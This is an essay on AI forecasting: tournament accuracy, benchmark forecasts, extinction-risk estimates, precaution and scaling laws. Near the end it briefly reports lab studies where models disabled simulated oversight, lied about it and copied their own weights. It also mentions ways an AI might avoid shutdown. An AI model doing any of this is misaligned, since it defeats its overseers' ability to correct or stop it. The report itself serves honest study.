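| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
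|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more on every question. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

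The experts expected faster technological progress in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. These results give some support to statistics over feeling, though they depend on the mix of questions. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule does well on both kinds, but it would have done badly on the Olympiad question.

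### Scores on mathematics and exam questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark, had already run into the same problem. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI would achieve by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

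When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, about the level they had expected in 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) shows that both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video recognition test and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which checks whether a system still recognizes images altered to fool it.

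The record MATH score came out on June 30, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasts would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The forecasters should still have allowed for such a jump, but the result of a contest with one deadline a year can depend on when a laboratory publishes a paper.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range the forecasters could give, which was their one reasonable excuse. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the limit might be why the MMLU result fell outside his range but doubted that it explained his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without any such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast distribution for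 2026.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that users of the forecasting website Metaculus had done about as well, and that Hypermind's forecasters had again predicted much too low a score on MMLU.

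He also looked at the 2022 tournament's first round, in which the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. He attributed this low figure to their failure to foresee the jump to 50.3%, and suggested that the experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. Forecasters who know the latest news can easily seem to have better judgment. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public.

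Even a forecast of a test score needs a careful resolution criterion. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH. The rules excluded calculators because many of the problems become much easier when a machine can try a thousand possible answers.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which plans to survey computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month for three years. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the questions for the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

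The panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, and to use 7% of US electricity, up from 1%, according to AIgazine. They gave a 23% chance to a rapid-progress scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at software engineering and makes major medical breakthroughs by itself. The electricity forecast should be fairly easy to score, but the scenario will be harder because the software part could come true years before the medical part.

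Most of these forecasts have deadlines in 2030 or later, but one event the panel considered has already happened. In the second wave, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI announced its solution to the fluid-flow problem about a year after that wave closed.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a June 2026 survey that repeated a question from the panel's first wave, on AI's effect on society by 2040, and also asked about dates for AGI. Surveying the same panel again has an advantage over AI Impacts' surveys, where the average can change because different people reply.

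Short summaries of the panel's answers have caused disputes. The institute had asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* rejected the word "bullish" to describe their answers and argued that the full report was much more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the matter, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

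### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems, or bots, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the early results. The bots trailed by 8.9 points per question on Metaculus's scoring scale in the last quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 28.6).

The interval for the 2024 quarter ran from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead, so the apparent widening of the gap may be partly due to chance. When *AI forecasting in 2026* was published, the professionals were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard.

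Bots could eventually ease the shortage of scored forecasts, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Researchers have tried to get scores sooner with hindcasts, which test bots on events that have already happened, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting the results because information about the outcome can leak into the test. Live contests avoid this leak but can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Even a clear win on questions that resolve within months would provide little evidence of how well either side can predict when AGI will arrive.

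### Errors in both directions

Some predictions have set dates that were too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction had not come true by November. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed to its projects, but employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant, so people could disagree about how wrong he was. In June 2026 he wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, so he seems to have been right about the direction but wrong about the date.

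Greenblatt has misjudged the pace of AI progress in both directions. He had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that AI had not reached that level. He then expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but by April he was predicting it would be faster.

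Sceptics have also underestimated AI progress. A reader of Greenblatt's post on Anthropic expected progress to plateau by the end of 2025, barring another architectural breakthrough. By Greenblatt's account, the length of the tasks that AI could complete in METR's tests instead doubled about every three and a half months in 2025 and jumped again at the start of 2026. The reader could still say that a breakthrough had occurred, because nobody had agreed on what would count as one. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI, but AI was solving half of them by June 2022.

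People who take rapid progress seriously have also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

### How much a miss proves

One miss proves little about a forecaster, even if it looks disastrous because the event was given only a 2.3% chance. If someone gives 2.3% to each of 100 independent events, and every probability is exactly right, there is still a 90% chance that at least one will happen. People are also more likely to remember the Olympiad forecast than the many unlikely events that, as predicted, never took place.

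Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, shows how much one miss should change a reader's confidence in a group of forecasters. Suppose the reader is 90% confident that the superforecasters' probabilities for AI were right and 10% confident that the experts' were. The experts gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so it was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' numbers. The reader's confidence in the experts should therefore rise from 10% to 29%, leaving 71% for the superforecasters.

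A run of misses in one direction can prove much more. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the separate probabilities:

superforecasters: 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000

experts: 0.086 × 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 ≈ 0.002, or 1 in 500

The four outcomes together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, so the reader's confidence in the experts should rise from 10% to 88%.

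But the outcomes were not independent, because general improvements in language models raise scores on many tests at once. In the most extreme case, the other three results would be certain whenever the least likely one, the gold medal, occurred. The probability of all four would then equal that of the gold medal alone, 2.3% or 8.6%, and the answer would again be 29%. The right answer lies between 29% and 88%, and the tournament's results can't narrow that range.

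A run of misses is much weaker evidence against a forecaster when the results depend on each other. Suppose one period in ten brings fast progress. Each of four surprising results has a 60% chance of happening in a fast period and a 2% chance in an ordinary one. A forecaster who knows these odds, but not which kind of period is coming, will give each result 7.8%. If the results were independent, all four would happen together about once in 27,000 periods. Because they all depend on the kind of period, they happen together about once in 77, almost always in a fast one. A forecaster who misses all four may have made only one mistake, failing to foresee which kind of period was coming.

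Misses from different years are better evidence, because a single surprise is less likely to explain them all. The jump on MATH came in 2022, the Olympiad result in 2025 and the surprises in software in 2026. Together they are fairly strong evidence that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on tests and on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence is weaker for anything else, since progress on altered images was slower than forecast and AI came to write 90% of code later than predicted.

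Forecasters can also overcorrect together. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many of them brought their dates forward at once after METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic. If that estimate turns out too high, these new forecasts will all be too early for the same reason, and their agreement will have added very little evidence.

### From one year to twenty

Accuracy over one year would be more useful if it helped people decide whose twenty-year forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament's most accurate participants held distinctive views about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

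Short-run skill may still be useful despite this result. With 38 resolved questions, luck accounts for part of anyone's score, and that random error pulls correlations towards zero. The most and least accurate groups of participants also differed very little, which made any relationship harder to detect. But nobody can use the tournament to argue that better forecasters worry more about AI, or less.

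Another set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The criterion is easy to check, but it depends on one person's opinion. The results will test how well people can forecast eight years ahead, while the tournament's longest forecasts run to 2100.

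## Probabilities of human extinction from AI

The longest-range forecasts in the 2022 tournament concerned human extinction, and AI was one of the causes participants had to consider. They had no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred. People still cite the percentages in debates about how strictly governments should control AI.

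### How far apart the estimates are

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) shows how widely the tournament's answers varied. The table gives each group's estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group answered below the first figure and a quarter above the last.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
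|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Among the experts, the 75th-percentile estimate was 48 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the same question, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from that sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a blog post by titotal that quotes this result, attributes it to anchoring, in which the first number people hear influences their own estimates. The lightning example may have lowered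 the answers, or the percentage format may have raised them, since people rarely use percentages below 1. Superforecasters, who regularly work with small probabilities, are presumably less easily swayed.

Months of argument did little to close the gap. The tournament's organizers reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They forecast the probability of "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which covered both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%,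 and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even that small movement was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

### Three ways to justify a probability

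Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think governments should not rely on them. They start from the political principle that a state that limits people's freedom must justify doing so in terms that reasonable people could accept. Anyone whose forecast supports such a limit must therefore be able to defend the number to a sceptic. They see three ways to do this.

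One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, so the difference between extinction by AI and a car accident is one of degree, but an extreme one.

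A forecaster can also work from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often larger impacts that nobody has seen occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

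The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found stories rather than quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. In one story, AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

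Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a good forecasting record doesn't justify trusting someone's unexplained probability of extinction, even if it might on other questions. First, skill may not carry over. A brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year would convince nobody. Second, when events are rare, it takes a very long time to tell from forecasters' scores who is right.

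### How many questions it takes to test a 1% forecast

Suppose a contest asks 38 questions, the same number as in the tournament's first results, all about rare, independent events. One forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and one of them is right. The chance that none of the events happens is 68% if the right figure is 1%, and 96% if it is 0.1%. In both cases the most likely result is that none happens, so that result would barely help show which forecaster is right.

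If one forecaster gives each of 630 events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance, the first expects 6.3 events to happen and the second 0.63. A judge could pick the first forecaster if three or more happen and the second otherwise. The judge would be wrong about 5% of the time if 1% is right and about 3% of the time if 0.1% is right. Keeping both error rates within 5% takes at least about 630 questions. Ranking the two by Brier score would take more than a thousand, because that score is less sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

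Narayanan and Kapoor calculate much larger numbers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the other forecaster scores better, a judge would need on the order of a trillion questions with the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, the judge would need a hundred million.

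Those totals depend on an assumption that contests can avoid. The two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so luck on the ordinary questions swamps the small difference on the rare ones. The number of questions needed is roughly

2.7 × (variance of the difference in scores) / (average difference in scores)²

With a floor of 1%, the forecasters' Brier scores differ by an average of about 0.00000033 per question. If they answer different questions, the variance is at least 0.1, and the comparison needs trillions of questions. If they answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them, so chance affects both scores equally on those questions. The variance then drops to about 0.0000000033, and the comparison needs roughly 100,000 questions, about 1,000 of them in the rare range.

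A contest with 1,000 rare and independent questions would be expensive but possible, so the scoring problem is less severe than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their case depends more on the lack of a reference class. A thousand questions about bank failures and epidemics could identify someone who is good at judging those events, but would leave open whether that person is also good at judging AI.

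Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards, though they overstate the effect. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, and they conclude from this that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of the range. But someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% possibility, so someone who reports 0.5% may think a negligible risk just as likely as a 1% risk.

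### Why careful people disagree by factors of thousands

In one survey that titotal charts, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. One of titotal's eight reasons for such a spread is that plentiful data may not help. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law, a curve on which each tenfold rise in deaths divides the frequency by the same factor. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years.

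titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The data span three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent that sets the steepness of the curve varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude a change of just 1 in the exponent alters the answer ten-million-fold. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and a curve fitted to them would describe present systems, while the worry is about future ones.

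People can also overestimate a risk because they know little about it. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may feel that any figure below 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower than 5%.

Breaking a forecast into many steps introduces new sources of error. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had to clear six hurdles with a 50% chance at each. At 70% per hurdle, the estimate would have been 12%, and at 30% it would have been 0.07%. Silver was probably also wrong to treat the hurdles as independent, because a candidate who clears the early ones is more likely to clear the rest. Forecasters often break the risk from AI into similar steps, and nobody has measured how much those steps depend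 on one another.

Once a respected thinker has published an estimate, others tend to settle near it, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Biases can push the estimates in either direction. Films about killer robots may raise them, while the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present lowers them. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the upward biases and say they leave the others aside because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

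### The case for stating a number

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the use of numbers in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that people make claims about the future anyway, and that listeners interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. Giving a number also lets others examine the reasoning behind it. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack cut off the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the first person, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, while the second, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

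The example supports Hickman's point better than intended, because the first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, already comes to 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the person stated. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had called both events "very unlikely".

Hickman also values numbers because forecasters can be held to account for them. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators denied that it would happen. Hickman would also use shorter-term forecasts about AI to see who understands the subject. So far, though, forecasters' accuracy in the tournament has shown no relation to their views on extinction.

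Numbers don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a harder objection: uncertainty about the risk of extinction is a problem for arguments against restrictions as well as for them. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Placing the burden of proof on people who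 want restrictions is a defensible view about legitimate government, but it can't show that the risk is low.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem whenever a technology develops faster than research on its effects. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but that "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks". The 2025 edition said early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary", so the new edition describes the risk of acting too early in stronger terms.

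The term has spread to other documents, including *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind's researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. They prepare for some risks now and defer others until more is known about the capabilities those risks would require.

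Critics think this language lowers the standard of proof. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects that the dilemma makes it acceptable to act on insufficient evidence. It was posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. In the discussion below the post, its author compared the reasoning to creationism, arguing that anyone can claim to have limited evidence for anything, and that if the stakes are high enough, even a very weak claim will seem to require action. Another participant answered that limited evidence is not the same as none, and that much useful evidence falls between rigorous studies and pseudoscience.

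The objection partly applies to the extinction percentages, which rest mainly on argument. It applies less to the report as a whole, because Bengio and colleagues give no probability of extinction and describe experts as divided. They also distinguish risks with robust evidence from those that depend on laboratory studies and theory.

### Evidence for belief and evidence for precaution

People can have good reason to guard against something they don't expect to happen, as anyone with fire insurance does. Suppose a disaster with probability p would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would cut the probability by a fraction r. On average, the precaution is worth its cost if

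p > C / (r × L)

For a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, a reporting rule that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worthwhile if p is above 0.01%. A halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion and cuts the risk by half is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. These costs are invented, but they show how the same probability can justify a cheap measure and not an expensive one. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would both justify the rule but not the halt, and the public's 1 in 30 million would justify neither.

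A government that decides whether to adopt the $1 billion rule makes a judgment about the risk, even if no official states a probability. Under the formula, a government that rejects the rule is acting as if p were below 0.01%, unless it doubts that the rule would work or has some other reason to object.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that decision theory leads to precaution when people are this uncertain about extreme outcomes. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

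Narayanan and Kapoor consider this reasoning dangerous because, if L includes everyone who might ever be born, almost any p justifies almost any cost. Pascal similarly argued that even a slight chance of God's existence makes belief rational. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree about r, because they believe restrictions on AI would increase the risk. If they are right, r is negative and no value of p can justify the restrictions, so better estimates of p would not settle that dispute.

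Another of their readers noticed that AI, unlike asteroids, gives forecasters no baseline in which nobody intervenes, because companies try to make their systems controllable in the ordinary course of business. Forecasters may therefore already be assuming precautions when they estimate p, as the participants did when they became less worried once policymakers paid attention. Citing those participants' lower numbers as a reason to drop the precautions would be circular.

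Some AI regulations need little evidence to justify them because their purpose is to produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because companies have little incentive to disclose dangers voluntarily. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

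Casper and colleagues consider process rules generally far less burdensome than substantive ones, but they may underestimate the burden. Still, the critic who made the comparison with creationism accepts part of their argument, agreeing that preliminary findings can justify funding more research. Several sceptics in the 2023 project also regarded a 1% risk as high. One thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance.

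### What would change the numbers

To move from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, a person would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Four independent findings, each four times as likely if catastrophe is coming, would be enough. But the two sides would first have to agree on how strongly each finding points to catastrophe, and they mostly disagree about that.

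The 2023 project asked both groups to name events, most of them due by 2030, that would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI system could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points. Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

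The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived. When the institute asked about severe harm of any kind over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing and about extinction in particular. The tournament's forecasters have already underestimated AI progress, which should count against the sceptics on how soon AI will surpass people but is little evidence on the other three questions.

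According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control of AI only if systems were able to undermine that control, tended to use that ability, and were deployed where they had the opportunity. Their evidence, all published before December 2025, came mostly from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights, the numbers that define it, to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to cause a loss of control.

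In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the year before the report. Evidence that such behavior occurs in ordinary use, without instructions that encourage it, should raise both groups' estimates. The estimates should fall if researchers find a training method that reliably prevents it, even in much more capable systems.

A few years without a disaster would be weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

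Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that critics who accuse their company, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer. The METR question partly remedies this, because both sides accepted it in advance, but its wording still needs work. One reader pointed out that "avoid being deactivated" could mean renting servers from several companies under different accounts, or breaking into secure computing centers, which is far harder. The two groups need to agree beforehand on which one counts, in case an AI can do only the first by 2030.

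## Predicting how well a model will predict text

Developers have trained many language models and measured how well each one predicts text. From those measurements, they can forecast a much larger model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, before they finish training it. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous collection of text. Few forecasts about AI rest so heavily on statistics; nobody can count past cases of extinction by AI, for example. But most people are asking broader questions about AI than this one.

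### How loss falls with computing power

To measure loss, a developer runs the model on text it did not train on and records the probability p it gave each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p). A token given a probability of 90% contributes 0.11, one given 50% contributes 0.69 and one given 1% contributes 4.6, so a lower loss means better predictions. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

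Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation, and a simple formula, known as a scaling law, describes the curve:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly what an author will write next. a sets how far above E the loss starts, and b sets how quickly the loss falls toward E as computation increases. Researchers measure L and C for many models and fit E, a and b to those measurements.

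Suppose the floor E is 1.80, the exponent b is 0.18, and a model has a loss of 1.96, which is 0.16 above the floor. Ten times as much computation multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.18), or 0.66, which shrinks it to about 0.11 and lowers the loss to 1.91. A second tenfold increase brings the loss to 1.87 and a third to 1.85. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before but lowers the loss by less, because it removes about a third of a gap that has already shrunk.

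### Two laws and a correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed curves of this kind over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their version had no floor, although they expected the loss to level off eventually. On their curve, each tenfold increase in well-allocated computation cut the loss by about 11%. They calculated that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

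The 2020 advice to use most additional computation for larger models was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computation. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same computation but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. They traced the 2020 mistake partly to the use of results from midway through long training runs to judge shorter runs. Those results were worse than short runs would have produced with settings chosen for their length.

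DeepMind's own paper also contained an error in one of its three methods, which fitted a formula for loss in terms of model size and amount of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched the points poorly and disagreed with the paper's other two methods. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. The interval for the exponent that relates the best model size to computation ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, the published intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

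Two years after DeepMind published its constants, outsiders found the mistake in them from a chart, without DeepMind's files. DeepMind's researchers then explained that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best answer. The correction supported their main conclusion. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the original constants give an ideal size of about 40 billion parameters, and the corrected ones give about 72 billion, close to the 70 billion DeepMind had chosen.

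### The GPT-4 prediction

A curve that fits past models may still fail on the next one, so a stricter test is to predict a model's loss before its training ends. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a test. Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a scaling law, including a minimum loss that more computation cannot reduce, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It used no partial results from GPT-4. The final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

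The prediction could easily have been wrong. In the example above, a model with a ten-thousandth of the computation would have a loss of 2.64, and the formula correctly predicts that the loss would fall to 1.96 with the full amount. A forecaster who used the same starting point and slope but left out the floor, as the 2020 law did, would predict 1.56, even though both curves would appear to fit the small models. A fault in the training run, or a change in how large models learn, could also have made the actual loss differ from the prediction.

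The prediction is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in public, because outsiders learned of it only after it had succeeded and OpenAI had no duty to publish a failure. Still, people who use the method continue to think well of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

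### From loss to ability

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to usefulness: how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming exercises in a benchmark called HumanEval. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

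A given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in what a model can do, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens don't matter much. Suppose one token in a thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and a new model gives the right step a 50% chance where the old one gave it 1%. The average loss falls by only 0.004. If the new model instead raised its probability for every correct token from 50% to 51%, the loss would fall by 0.020, five times as much, and users might never notice.

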